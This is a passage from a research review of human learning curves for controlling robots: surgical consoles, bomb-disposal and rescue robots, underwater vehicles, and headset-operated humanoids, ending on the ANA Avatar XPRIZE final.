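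Mentors also make beginners look better. The residents in Thomaschewski and colleagues' programme had to watch at least 30 operations and assist in at least 40. At the console, they started with minor steps and moved on to larger ones or simple operations, always under supervision. If a hospital counts such an operation as the trainee's case, its time and outcome depend partly on the mentor. The rest of the team is learning too, and slow docking adds to the operating times in the surgeon's learning curve even if the surgeon is already proficient.

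The length of a series also matters, as Lin and colleagues demonstrated. *Impact of video-assisted thoracoscopic and open surgical experience on the learning curve* reports that surgeons learned robotic lobectomy, the removal of a lobe of the lung, in 23 cases if they came from keyhole surgery and 21 if they came from open surgery. Each group had only 30 patients, so the method could not have found a turning point at case 60.

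Better training does not seem to have reduced the counts. The average was 57 cases in studies published before 2020 and 68 in later ones, a difference Tokas and colleagues did not find significant. Surgeons may now be attempting harder cases, or the counts may depend too much on method to show faster learning even if it had occurred.

### Patient outcomes

Some outcomes keep improving long after the first few dozen operations. For prostate removal, Tokas and colleagues found that each measure levelled off within the range shown in the table.

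| Measure | Cases to plateau |
|---|---|
| Complications | 15–250 |
| Cancer at the edge of the removed tissue | 50–300 |
| Return of the cancer | 30–250, or no link with experience |
| Urinary continence | 200–500 |
| Sexual potency | 200–300 |

A positive margin means that a pathologist found cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue, so the surgeon may have left some cancer behind. Deb, Naushad and colleagues (2025), in *Learning curve's impact on positive surgical margins in RALRP*, combined 22 studies and found positive margins in 28% of patients whose surgeons had done up to 100 robotic prostate removals. The rate was 22% for surgeons with 101 to 200 operations and 18% for those with 401 to 500. Surgeons with poor results may stop operating before they reach 400 cases, which could explain part of the decline.

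Experience made much less difference to whether the cancer returned, which matters more to patients. Bravi and colleagues describe in UroToday their analysis of 8,101 patients and 46 surgeons at nine institutions. After adjusting for the severity of the cancer, they found no statistically significant overall relationship between a surgeon's experience and the risk of recurrence, as detected by a blood test. Patients had an 82.5% chance of being free of recurrence after five years if their surgeon had done 10 previous robotic operations, and an 84.1% chance if the surgeon had done 1,000. Earlier research on open and keyhole prostate removal had found clear improvement with experience.

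These results are compatible with the fall in positive margins. If a positive margin raised a patient's risk of recurrence by 15 percentage points, cutting the rate of positive margins from 28% to 18% would prevent only 1.5 recurrences per 100 patients. Bravi and colleagues estimated about the same difference in recurrences between surgeons who had done 10 operations and those who had done 1,000.

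A surgeon's early robotic patients had nearly the same cancer control as later ones, even though most studies show that early operations take longer. Bravi and colleagues suggest that the robot may be easier to learn or that robotic surgeons may get better training. Supervision could also contribute, because a mentor who steps in at difficult moments protects the patient whether or not the trainee has learned anything.

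### Learning the robot and learning the operation

In their first robotic cases, surgeons learn to use the console while learning, or relearning, how to do the operation. Separating the two requires surgeons who lack only one of these skills.

Solaini, Cavaliere and colleagues (2023), in *Differences in the learning curve of robotic transabdominal preperitoneal inguinal hernia repair*, compared two surgeons who had never done this type of hernia repair, either by keyhole surgery or with a robot. One already performed about 80 robotic operations a year, and the other was a trainee new to robotic surgery. The turning point in the learning curve came at case 35 for the robot expert and case 20 for the trainee, which seems to suggest that robotic experience slows learning.

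The raw times suggest the opposite. The expert's median time fell from 67 minutes before the turning point to 52 after it, while the trainee's fell from 90 to 65. After 20 cases, the trainee was only about as fast as the expert had been during the expert's own learning phase. The trainee's very slow first case helped produce the early turning point.

The expert already knew the robot, so most of that surgeon's 15-minute improvement probably came from learning the operation. If learning the operation also saved the trainee 15 minutes, the other 10 minutes of the trainee's 25-minute improvement came from learning the robot. This estimate is rough because it compares two people whose learning phases differed in length. The trainee had also assisted in more than 150 robotic procedures, and the expert mentored the trainee in person throughout the learning period.

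Solaini and colleagues also discuss series by Proietti and by Kudsi, in which the surgeons already knew how to do the keyhole repair. Together the studies cover all four combinations of experience.

| | New to this hernia repair | Experienced in the keyhole version |
|---|---|---|
| New to the robot | Turning point at case 20; 90 minutes falling to 65 | Turning point at about case 9 (Proietti) |
| Experienced with the robot | Turning point at case 35; 67 minutes falling to 52 | Times about 30% shorter than in Solaini's series, both early and late (Kudsi) |

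The pattern is consistent with the operation taking longer to learn than the robot, but it comes from only a handful of surgeons at different hospitals. A proper study would recruit many surgeons for each of the four groups and assign them cases of similar difficulty. It would record who controlled the robot during each step and compare raw times and outcomes. It would also test the surgeons regularly on simple console exercises, which require no surgical knowledge, to track their skill with the robot separately.

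This distinction helps explain why findings on prior experience seem to conflict. In the pig experiment, keyhole experience gave no clear advantage on a single standardised task that everyone had just watched on video. It seems to matter a great deal in real operations. *Factors affecting the learning curve in robotic colorectal surgery* describes a study of two surgeons starting robotic rectal surgery. The surgeon who had done 1,500 keyhole operations showed almost no learning curve, while the one who had done 400 showed a clear curve for operating time, length of stay and major complications.

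*Learning Curve for Robotic Colorectal Surgery* cites a larger contrast in surgeons' first 15 robotic cases. Those with extensive keyhole experience, who had also completed structured robotic training, averaged 201 minutes per operation, with complications in 2.7% of cases. Those without keyhole experience averaged 254 minutes, with complications in 21.4%. Experienced surgeons know the anatomy, the order of the steps and how to handle bleeding, which is useful with any instrument. *Robotic Colorectal Surgery* cites an early study that similarly concluded that even inexperienced surgeons soon learn to control the robot and tie good knots with it, but that advanced operations require full surgical training.

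The hours beginners spend learning the console are the relevant human benchmark for how fast people learn to control an unfamiliar robot body, because the dozens or hundreds of cases surgeons need before their results level off mostly reflect how long it takes to learn surgery. Even those hours make people look like faster learners than they are, since the da Vinci's designers built its controls around hand skills that adults already have.

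### Changing robots and taking breaks

Researchers can also separate learning the robot from learning the operation by giving surgeons a new robot for an operation they already know. The Hugo, made by Medtronic, has pistol-shaped grips and an open screen that the surgeon views through 3D glasses. *Medtronic's Hugo™ robotic surgery system for robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* cites two studies in which surgeons with robotic experience needed fewer than ten cases to make the transition, though the grips took longer to learn than other parts of the system.

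In *Skills transfer from the DaVinci® system to the Hugo™ RAS system*, a surgeon who had done more than 1,000 prostate removals with the da Vinci showed no relevant change in operating time on the Hugo. Incontinence after three months was more common among the Hugo patients, but this could be chance, since there were only 19 Hugo patients and 11 da Vinci patients.

Trainees had more trouble switching consoles when the task was difficult. In *Transferability of robotic console skills by early robotic surgeons* (Larkins, Mohan and colleagues, 2022), ten trainees did four simulated exercises on both consoles, half starting with each. On the three easier exercises, switching made no significant difference to their times. On the hardest, which involved threading a needle through rings, both groups took longer to reach proficiency on their second console. One group's average rose from 368 seconds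 to 733. Larkins and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have contributed, since this was the last exercise in an intensive session.

*Assessing effectiveness and skill transferability in multi-platform simulated training for robotic surgical skills* (Liu, Burr and colleagues, 2025) found only five studies of transfer in early training, all with at least a moderate risk of bias. In one, surgeons with robotic experience did a simple exercise on the Hugo robot in a median of 38.5 seconds, compared with 60 for beginners. The experienced robotic surgeons were also significantly faster than keyhole surgeons, so some of their skill was specific to robots.

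In another study, five surgeons with more than 250 operations on the multi-arm da Vinci switched to the single-port model, whose arms move differently from the ones they were used to. Expert ratings of their work fell from 27.0 to 24.1, while ratings of beginners' work stayed low on both models.

Robots also differ in how easy they are to start using. In a third study, 27 students had three minutes to move six pins with each of four robots. All the students finished in time with the da Vinci X, but none did with the Versius, a rival from CMR Surgical. The study did not test that difference statistically, but the gap is a reason not to treat results from the da Vinci as typical of robots in general.

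Console skill fades within weeks, more for some surgeons and tasks than for others. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 16 urologists who stopped operating for six weeks. When they returned to the simulator, they were slower, less accurate and more likely to knock instruments together, and trainees lost more accuracy than experts. In another study, 11 residents trained to proficiency and then kept practising on a simulator. After eight weeks they could still drive a needle as well as before, but two other exercises took over 20% longer.

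Evidence on longer breaks comes from microsurgery, which surgeons do by hand under a microscope. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, after a year off, people kept about 76% of the speed they had gained in training, 68% of the reduction in errors and 60% of the improvement in quality. They regained most of the lost speed on an immediate second attempt, which resembles the rapid relearning in Smith and colleagues' experiments. Quality stayed below its earlier level, so a returning operator may regain speed before quality.

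## Operators of bomb-disposal and rescue robots

A da Vinci console gives surgeons a 3D view and instruments that copy their hand movements. Operators of bomb-disposal and rescue robots usually have neither, and they drive over ground they may never have seen. Their record is therefore a better guide to how people cope with a machine that feels little like their own body.

### The robot and its controls

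A typical bomb-disposal robot has two tracks, a jointed arm with a gripper, and a few cameras. The operator works out of sight of the robot, watching video and controlling it with joysticks, switches or a touchscreen. Driving involves only two degrees of freedom, but the arm may have six.

In joint-by-joint control, each command moves one joint. To push the gripper straight forward, the operator must move the shoulder and elbow together by different amounts, as people did with the simulated arm in Howard and Alvarez-Hidalgo's experiment. In gripper control, the operator indicates where the gripper should go, and software works out the joint angles. Gripper control is easier to learn, but the elbow may swing into something the operator isn't watching.

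*Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006), a review for the US Army, describes the operator's view as a keyhole. A camera on the gripper shows the target up close, and a camera on the body shows the arm from outside. Operators who switch between them must remember what the last one showed. To see a whole room, they must deliberately turn the robot or its camera. Ingurgio, a psychologist at a US Army research institute, argues that such decisions add substantially to the mental load and that operators need training in them.

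Depth is also hard to judge. In 2012, nearly all bomb-disposal robots had single-lens, standard-definition cameras (Tyczka, Wright and colleagues, 2012, *Study of high-definition and stereoscopic head-aimed vision for improved teleoperation*). Operators judged distance from shadows and similar cues, or extended the robot's arm until it touched the object, which could set off the bomb.

A low camera makes the problem worse. On flat ground, an object at distance d appears arctan(h/d) below the horizon when viewed from height h. Objects three and four metres away are 6.3 degrees apart for a standing adult with eyes 1.6 metres up, but only 1.4 degrees apart for a camera 30 centimetres up.

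Slopes can be invisible in a robot's camera image. Chen and colleagues cite accidents at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, in which operators thought evenly sloping ground was level. Even small errors can wreck a robot. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi warn in *Counter-Improvised Explosive Device Training Using Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* that being ten degrees out of line while descending a staircase can be catastrophic.

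### Practice with ordinary and stereo video

If poor depth perception limits operators' performance, a stereo camera should help them, even after practice. *Learning effects in telemanipulation with monoscopic versus stereoscopic remote viewing* (Drascic, Milgram and Grodski, 1989) compared stereo with ordinary video while people learned a bomb-disposal task. Stereo made highly repetitive tasks easier regardless of the operator's experience, according to the summary in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*.

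HFI DTC (2012), a British defence research centre for human factors, describes two further experiments that Drascic and Grodski published in 1993. In the first, eight munitions technicians with varying experience moved blocks, aimed a bomb-disposal weapon and lowered an X-ray plate between two briefcases. Stereo made no significant difference on any task. In the second, eight expert operators did better with stereo at moving objects, aiming the weapon and placing the plate. Stereo did not help them identify which four of eight devices were complete and would function.

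The less experienced technicians may still have been struggling with the controls, so a better picture helped them little, while the experts had mastered the controls and needed to see better. But the tasks were not identical, and each experiment had only eight participants, so the first experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

Drascic and Grodski noted that operators rarely tried to lower an X-ray plate behind a bomb remotely, because it was so difficult without depth perception. A list of what operators normally did with these robots would therefore have left out something the hardware could do.

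Pepper, Cole and colleagues (1978), in *Operator Performance Using Conventional Or Stereo Video Displays*, found that operators responded faster and made fewer errors with a stereo display than with a conventional one. Operators also improved over repeated sessions, by similar amounts with either display. Pepper and colleagues concluded that with practice the operators were probably learning to handle that particular manipulator.

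Stereo does not help in every task. HFI DTC describes a test in which people driving a real Talon bomb-disposal robot around cones finished faster with stereo but hit about as many cones as without it. In another experiment, people moved objects with a simulated robot arm and made fewer errors with four ordinary views from different sides than with one stereo view. The difference disappeared when the researchers added reference lines to the three-dimensional display. Operators seem to need reliable depth information, and stereo is only one way to provide it.

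### How much training is enough?

*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* examined when operators stop improving in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Each operator trained for 20 to 25 minutes before the first of five runs. To move on to the runs, they had to complete a different obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision.

The runs included two disturbances, each lasting 30 seconds. In one, noise in the laser sensor made the robot's automatic driving unreliable. In the other, the operator had to judge whether pairs of objects on a second screen were identical. Half of the participants decided when to switch between manual and automatic driving. For the other half, the robot's software could also make the switch.

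Both groups improved, and neither was significantly faster. After a session of about 75 minutes, both still trailed the expert, which suggests that neither had levelled off, but the expert was one of the experimenters and did only one run in each mode. The experiment did not establish how much practice would be enough.

Other short studies have the same limitation. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* cites a 2015 experiment by Armstrong and colleagues in which people driving robots through a gap improved significantly over an hour of practice without reaching a plateau. In a 2016 experiment by Talha and colleagues, people using a remote arm to pick up and place objects became faster over five trials, and the differences between participants shrank.

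These studies show that beginners can drive a tracked or wheeled robot usefully within an hour, similar to the time people need to start using the Third Thumb or the da Vinci. They don't estimate how long mastery takes.

### Training in parts and in simulators

Armies often train operators before a robot is available, or teach driving, camera work and arm control separately. McDermott, Carolan and Wickens (2012), in *Part Task Training Methods in Simulated and Realistic Tasks*, note that this part-task training has had mixed success in preparing people for the whole job, compared with practising the skills together from the start.

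A likely reason is that an operator on patrol has to divide attention between steering, looking for threats and reporting what the camera shows. Practising each task separately gives the operator no practice in doing this.

The order of training may matter too. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* describes a study by Poncela and colleagues of driving tasks in which the operator and the robot shared control. People who began with complex tasks showed no further learning when they moved on to simple ones. Those who began with simple tasks were still learning when they reached the complex ones, but they used what they had already learned and were more efficient. For a machine with an arm and several cameras, this supports adding complexity gradually, provided the trainee eventually practices all the tasks together.

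### Measuring a skill that fades

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed standard tests for response robots and later adapted the tests to measure the robots' operators. Jacoff and colleagues at NIST describe four exercises in 2015 at which more than 200 bomb technicians trained with more than 100 robots.

The exercises used 30 tests in seven lanes. Ten tests covered basic skills such as following a line forwards and in reverse, pointing a camera, and touching or extracting objects. Fifteen involved simulated bombs in packages, in vehicles or on people, and five involved obstacles such as doors, stairs and hallways. In the timed trials, operators worked out of sight of the robot, and preferably out of earshot, so that they had to rely on the controls and screens.

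Each test usually lasts ten minutes, and the operator's score is their rate of success as a percentage of an expert's rate with the same robot. If the expert completes 20 tasks and a technician completes nine, the technician scores 45%. Jacoff and colleagues give an example scale in which below 40% is novice, 40% to 79% is proficient, and 80% or more is expert. The scores are more useful for tracking one person on one robot than for comparing people on different robots, because a technician at 60% on a fast machine may get more done than one at 90% on a slow machine.

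The expert operator comes from the robot's manufacturer, which has every reason to choose someone good, and NIST treats that person's performance as the robot's capability. This is the hardware claim in practice. The expert's performance is a sound minimum for what the robot can do, but a better operator or controller might get more out of the same machine.

To pass a NIST robot test, the expert must complete 10 repetitions without a fault, 20 with at most one, or 30 with at most three. If each repetition were independent and succeeded 80% of the time, the robot and expert would pass about one time in five. A pass therefore gives roughly 80% confidence that the true success rate is above 80%. That standard is reasonable for comparing robots, but a technician facing a live bomb would want a much higher one.

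Jacoff and colleagues call operators' skills "very perishable", but give no measurements of how fast they fade. The claim is plausible, because surgeons lose some console skill within weeks and many robot operators practise less often. In a 2004 study, Marble and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to get used to a search-and-rescue robot. The researchers considered this too short but realistic, because an operator would train once and then use the robot infrequently.

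The larger gap is the lack of published learning curves for working bomb technicians. Jacoff and colleagues report how many technicians took the tests, but not how their scores changed with practice. Drascic and Grodski compared displays among technicians and experts, but did not follow anyone from one level to the other. Police and military units may hold suitable records, since the tests produce a score at every attempt. Researchers can at least try to estimate how many hours surgeons need to reach a plateau, but they cannot do this for bomb technicians without published curves.

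### Performance in the field

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, teams used six different robots at the World Trade Center to search for victims and examine spaces beneath the rubble. Chen and colleagues describe one robot that got stuck on a metal rod. Its operator could not tell what was wrong from the onboard video. Other operators had trouble judging the size of openings and whether the robot could climb over an obstacle. Rubble contains few intact objects of familiar size, so operators lacked one of the main cues for judging depth in a flat image.

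According to *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, robot operators had minimal training after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 because the work was urgent. They learned on the job how to make the robots open doors and cross rubble and stairs, while under stress and wearing protective clothing that made the controls harder to use.

Many failures had nothing to do with the operator's skill. Chen and colleagues cite a 2004 review by Carlson and Murphy, which covered ten studies of 15 ground robots. The robots typically ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures. The most common failures involved the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, for example when debris jammed a track. Mud and moisture also covered camera lenses, and weak radio links interrupted the video.

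Field experience has led many researchers to recommend that the robot do some of the work itself. To support the use of software that assists the operator, *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* cites studies of the World Trade Center response and of the trials for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition for disaster-response robots. Better cameras and displays have been slow to arrive. Sheh and Mees (2016) observe that few of the methods researchers have developed to improve operators' situational awareness have reached operational use. They proposed adding cheap wide-angle cameras to an existing bomb-disposal robot.

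### Does awareness limit trained operators?

Researchers use "situational awareness" to mean an operator's understanding of where the robot is, what surrounds it and what state it is in. A common view is that a lack of this awareness limits trained operators more than a lack of skill with the controls does.

There is good evidence that practice alone does not solve the problem. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks cite experiments in which operators generally had poor awareness even when they were more familiar with their robots and the robots had more sensors. The experts in Drascic and Grodski's second experiment knew how to use the controls but still did better with a better picture. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which people were worse at keeping their bearings and identifying objects when they saw a place through remote video than when they walked through it. In another study they describe,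 people searched more successfully when they could turn a camera independently of the robot.

Other evidence suggests that skill with the controls still matters. Pepper and colleagues' participants kept improving with both displays, apparently because they were learning to handle the manipulator. In the search-and-rescue simulation, the expert was faster than beginners who had the same screen. The expert may have steered better, but may also have had better judgement about where to look and when to let the robot drive. Ingurgio's advice about turning the robot to see a room implies that awareness is partly a skill.

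The evidence therefore indicates that poor awareness remains a major limit after training, especially in unfamiliar places, but nobody has shown that skill with the controls has stopped mattering. A proper test would train operators until their performance levelled off, then improve the view for some and the controls for others. If awareness were the main limit, a better view would help more than better controls.

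When an operator fails because the picture is poor, the failure is weak evidence about what the robot's body could do or how well an AI that made better use of its sensors would control it. An AI that received only the same narrow video would lack the same information, and general-purpose AI models given robots to control also lose track of where the robot is. But software can use sensor data that a person could not absorb from a screen. Jacoff and colleagues note that, by 2015, competition robots had for years been building maps with lasers and searching automatically for hazard labels, although bomb squads and rescue teams did not yet have that ability.

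## Pilots of underwater vehicles

An underwater vehicle can drift away when its pilot lets go of the controls, because the water around it moves, while a tracked robot usually stays where it is. The pilot also has to work with cameras in poor visibility, as bomb technicians do. Unlike bomb disposal, the offshore industry publishes figures for how much practice its pilots need.

### The vehicle and the water

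A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is an uncrewed submersible that a pilot controls through a cable, called a tether, which also carries video back. The rest of the system typically consists of a control unit at the surface and machinery for managing the tether (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Sensory augmentation for subsea robot teleoperation*). The heaviest work-class vehicles operate at depths of around 3,000 metres. They move using motor-driven propellers (thrusters), and many have two arms, one to hold on to a structure while the other does the work.

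The pilot often works with a co-pilot or sensor specialist, who helps manage the sonar and positioning data. The cameras show only part of the scene. Stein, writing for the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute, describes pilots having to turn an SUV-sized vehicle to glimpse an animal just outside the frame.

Currents make steering harder. Suppose a pilot drives at one metre per second through the water while a current of half a metre per second pushes from the left. If the pilot steers straight ahead, the vehicle is five metres off course after ten seconds. To stay on course, the pilot has to point the vehicle 30 degrees to the left, which cuts its forward speed to 0.87 metres per second. If the current then reverses and the pilot keeps the same heading, the vehicle moves off course to the left at one metre per second.

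The same joystick input moves the vehicle differently over the seabed when the current changes. The people in Smith and colleagues' experiment could learn to push back against the robot because its force followed a fixed rule, but a pilot has to keep estimating the current, often from particles drifting past the camera. The vehicle is also slow to speed up and coasts after the pilot releases the joystick, so the pilot has to brake early. The tether adds drag and can snag.

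### How long pilots train

The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), a trade body, publishes a framework on which offshore companies base their own training schemes. Under IMCA's *Guidance on Competence Assurance and Assessment* (2011), a new pilot starts at Grade II. Promotion to Grade I requires a nominal 180 days offshore and at least 100 hours of piloting, of which up to 40 can be on a simulator. Becoming a senior pilot takes another 360 days and 100 hours. IMCA's *The Competence Process* (2021) repeats the 180 days and 100 hours. Some employers ask for more. For example, ROVOP's job advertisement *ROV Pilot Technician* specifies 150 hours.

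A hundred hours over 180 days is only about 33 minutes a day. Piloting is one of 11 competences at Grade II, which also include preventative maintenance, fault finding and emergency response. Grade I pilots also need to know how to fit the end connections to a tether. Most recruits have already trained in a mechanical or electrical trade, so they learned much of what they needed before the 180 days began.

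IMarEST's *Remote Operating Vehicle (ROV) Pilot*, a career guide from a professional body for marine engineers, describes up to two years as a trainee and then one or two years of piloting under supervision before a pilot works independently. That time covers learning the whole trade. The 100 hours are a better guide to how long it takes to learn piloting, but they are a condition for promotion rather than a measurement of when pilots stop improving. Pilots might be proficient much sooner, or keep improving long afterwards.

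A recent change in the industry may provide better evidence. IMCA's *Guidance on competence assurance and assessment* (2025) added a grade for remote pilots, and IMCA (2025) published requirements for a separate introductory course for them. Records of people who enter by this route could show how quickly they learn to pilot when they have less of the rest of the trade to learn.

*Enhancing Subsea ROV Operations*, by Xia, McSweeney and colleagues, surveyed pilots, service companies and others in 2025. Sixty per cent agreed that training for current systems was inadequate, and 84% that the controls were not user-friendly. Everyone who answered the question considered proficiency in navigation and control important, while 62.5% said the same of troubleshooting. The survey had 40 complete responses, but the percentages imply that only about 25 people answered each of these questions. Only a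 fifth of respondents described themselves as front-line pilots.

### From a simulator to a real vehicle

In 2011, IMCA was still trying to work out how an hour on a simulator compared with an hour offshore. *Human Factors Implications of the use of Technical Aids* (Guest, 2011) tested this on a small scale at Britain's National Marine Aquarium. Forty pupils aged 14 to 16 steered a small ROV through an obstacle course in a tank, seeing only the video from its camera.

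Guest divided the pupils into four groups of ten. Everyone did a few basic manoeuvres to learn the controls, and the fourth group had no other practice. Two groups did four practice runs on a simulator, one with realistic graphics and the other with simpler ones, and a third did four practice runs with the real vehicle. All four groups then did four recorded runs with the real vehicle. The table gives the averages for the first and last recorded runs.

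| Practice beforehand | Time, first run | Time, fourth run | Collisions, first run | Collisions, fourth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 242 s | 131 s | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Simpler simulator | 154 s | 84 s | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Realistic simulator | 148 s | 87 s | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Real vehicle | 116 s | 83 s | 4.1 | 3.4 |

The unpractised group's times over the four runs were 242, 176, 148 and 131 seconds. The group that had practised with the real vehicle took 116 seconds on its first recorded run, which was its fifth counting practice, and then 101, 86 and 83. Placed end to end, the two sets of times form a plausible learning curve of eight runs, in which completion time falls by about two-thirds.

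After four simulator runs, pupils began on the real vehicle at roughly the level that the group without simulator practice reached on its third run, so the simulator runs at first helped about as much as two real ones. The simulator groups then improved quickly, and by their fourth real run they were as fast as the pupils who had done all eight runs with the real vehicle.

More realistic graphics did not significantly change completion time. Pupils who had used the simpler simulator had more collisions than those who had practised with the real vehicle, perhaps because the simulator lacked the shadows and lens distortion that affect how people judge distance. But the two simulator groups did not differ statistically significantly in collisions.

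Pupils who spent more time playing computer games were slightly faster, but the correlation was only −0.21 and could have been due to chance. Every pupil played for more than five hours a week, so the experiment could not compare people who play games with people who don't.

The course was also much easier than work at sea. The aquarium had cut slits in the obstacles to let the tether through and installed a runner to keep it hanging above the vehicle. The results suggest that beginners can learn basic steering within a few short runs, but they are little evidence of how well beginners would handle a long tether or a strong current.

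### Sensing the current

Several experiments have tested whether pilots would steer better if they could sense the current directly. In *Visual-haptic feedback for ROV subsea navigation control*, Xia, You and Du (2023) asked 30 people to steer a simulated ROV along a 90-metre straight line. Currents of up to 0.75 metres per second pushed it off course, and participants could see at most five metres ahead.

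Everyone did the task four ways, in random order. In one, they had only the camera view, with floating dust as a cue to the flow. In another, they wore a suit with 40 vibrating units, which buzzed on the side the water was pushing from. In a third, arrows in their headset showed the direction and speed of the flow. In the last, they had both the suit and the arrows.

| Information about the current | Average distance from the line |
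|---|---|
| Camera view only | 7.7 m |
| Arrows | 3.5 m |
| Vibrating suit | 2.7 m |
| Suit and arrows | 2.3 m |

All three aids significantly improved on the camera view, but did not differ significantly from one another. The benefit therefore seems to have come mainly from knowing what the current was doing, whether people felt it or saw it. The simulator had data on the flow all around the vehicle. A real ROV would need sensors to measure it, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such data are usually sparse.

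A second experiment, *ROV teleoperation via human body motion mapping* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2023), changed the controls as well. Thirty students steered a simulated vehicle either with a joystick or by leaning and turning their bodies while a suit let them feel the flow. When they tried to hold the vehicle still for a minute, it moved a total of 41 metres with the joystick, 15 metres with body control, and 12 metres with body control if they could adjust its sensitivity.

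The vehicle's average distance from its target did not differ significantly between the methods, so the main improvement was that people made fewer unnecessary movements. The experiment cannot separate the effect of body control from that of the suit, and the new system also included software that smoothly turned the vehicle to match the person's posture.

*SubSense* (Chen, Blow and colleagues, 2025) moved from simulation to a real ROV in a small tank. Eight people had up to 30 minutes with each of two control methods to solve a puzzle by moving discs between three towers. One method used a conventional first-person video view. The other used a headset that turned the vehicle when the wearer tilted their head, and a glove that controlled the gripper and triggered a vibration when the gripper grasped something.

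With the headset and glove, people had fewer collisions, needed less outside help, and moved more deliberately. But several stopped early because they felt disoriented, which would also have given them less time to collide. Participants found steering with the hand-held joystick unintuitive and noticed that latency increased after about ten minutes. A system that helps for a few minutes may therefore be unsuitable for a long shift. In the industry survey, 48% of respondents worried that a headset and suit would add to pilots' fatigue.

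A 3D view may help pilots even when the controls stay the same. *Catching Jellies in Immersive Virtual Reality* (Elor, Thang and colleagues, 2021) compared headset and desktop control for capturing jellyfish, which requires a pilot to judge the distance to a drifting animal. *A Shared Autonomy System for Precise and Efficient Remote Underwater Manipulation* (Phung, Billings and colleagues) cites a study in which a 3D headset view cut completion time by more than half with the same control method.

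### Experienced pilots and beginners

Phung and colleagues also compared experienced ROV pilots with beginners, using a real hydraulic arm in a laboratory. Six pilots and eight beginners used a conventional controller to pick up a wooden block and put it in a basket, watching by video from another room. The beginners had practised for 25 minutes while looking directly at the arm, and the pilots had warmed up for ten minutes.

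The team divided each group's average completion time by its success rate, to allow for the extra attempts that failures would require. By this measure, the pilots improved from 195 seconds on the first trial to 73 on the sixth, about half an hour later, and the beginners improved from 244 to 129. The four trials in between used slower video, so these figures do not show an ordinary learning curve.

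The pilots were only 20% faster than the beginners at first, but 44% faster by the end. Part of a pilot's skill therefore seems to depend on knowing a particular arrangement of cameras and controls, and an experienced person seems able to learn a new arrangement quickly. The groups were small, though, and one pilot's failure on the first trial accounts for some of the slow start. Without the adjustment for failures, the pilots' first average time would have been about 163 seconds.

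Three of the six experienced pilots and six of the eight beginners crashed the arm at least once during the study, mostly after making large movements when the video was slow.

In an alternative system, people chose a target in a headset, and software planned and carried out the arm's movement. Only one person crashed the arm this way, and pilots and beginners did not differ significantly in speed. At the normal video rate, the system was no faster than the conventional controller, but it let beginners do the job without learning to control each movement of the arm.

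### Equipment designed for remote handling

The offshore industry has also changed the equipment that ROVs work on. Engineers fit underwater installations with large handles for grippers, guides that steer a plug into its socket, and standard-sized valve fittings that a powered tool can turn. The international standard ISO 13628-8 covers these features. Without them, a pilot would have to use a gripper for work that a diver does with two hands and a sense of touch.

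Some vehicles also have station-keeping autopilots, which use the thrusters to hold the vehicle in place while the pilot works with the arms. According to Xia, Xu and colleagues, existing versions generally respond only after the vehicle has begun to drift, so they do not hold it perfectly still. Most ROV operations still rely on a pilot's direct control, according to the industry survey.

Even the experiments used adapted equipment. The SubSense discs had a central piece for the gripper to hold, and they slid easily into place when dropped. In Phung and colleagues' laboratory, visual markers on the tools helped the software find them.

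These adaptations matter when forecasters use pilots' skill as a benchmark. When a pilot turns a standard valve while an autopilot holds the vehicle steady, the pilot succeeds partly because of the fitting and the software, and the same vehicle might fail with a valve designed for a diver's hands. An AI that took over offshore work would have the same fittings and autopilots, so pilots' performance there is a relevant benchmark. It is a much weaker guide to what a pilot or an AI could do in a shipwreck or anywhere else that hasn't been adapted for robots.

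## Operating robot arms and humanoids by headset or hand-held controls

Pilots of underwater robots mostly work on equipment that engineers have adapted for grippers, but companies that build humanoid robots promise machines that can use the cups, drawers and dishwashers people already own. A humanoid's operator usually controls two arms at once, often along with a movable head and wheels or legs. These are too many parts to control with a pair of joysticks, so engineers map the robot's body onto the operator's.

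### Ways of mapping a person onto a robot

One common set-up is a virtual-reality headset with two hand-held controllers. Software tracks the position and angle of each controller and moves the robot's gripper to match, while a trigger opens and closes the gripper. The operator can reach naturally and look around by turning their head, but cannot control fingers separately. The controllers can vibrate but cannot push back against the operator's hands. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Flash ALOHA* that headset systems can be slow to respond and give the operator no sense of when the robot's joints have reached their limits.

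Hand tracking replaces the controllers with cameras or gloves that follow the operator's fingers, and the robot's fingers copy them as closely as their different shape allows. With cameras alone, the operator feels no resistance when the robot grips an object. Some gloves have brakes that stop the operator's fingers when the robot's hand meets an object.

A copy arm, which engineers call a leader arm, has the same arrangement of joints as the robot's arm but is lighter and often smaller. The operator moves it by hand, and each joint of the robot's arm follows the matching joint of the copy, so the operator can feel which postures the robot can reach. A robot with different arms needs a different copy, and basic versions don't let the operator feel force from the objects the robot touches.

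An exoskeleton straps to the operator's arms and hands, and its motors can push back against them. It preserves whole-arm movement and some of the force, but it is bulky, expensive and harder to fit to people of different sizes. With one such system, very short operators had a smaller reach and trouble getting to the foot pedal.

### The ANA Avatar XPRIZE final

The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a $10 million competition that ran from 2018 to 2022, tested these kinds of equipment with operators from outside the teams that built them. Seventeen teams reached the final in Long Beach, California, in November 2022. The operators were judges, and each team learned which judge it would get only an hour before its run, according to *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023). The team then had 45 minutes to train the judge, who had up to 25 minutes to complete the course.

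The course had ten tasks in a fixed order, and failing one ended the run. The judge drove the robot to a desk, introduced themselves to a "mission commander" and repeated back the instructions. The judge then threw a switch, crossed about 40 metres of floor, picked out a full canister by its weight, placed it in a slot and steered around obstacles. The last two tasks were to unscrew a bolt with a power drill and to find a rough stone by touch among hidden stones.

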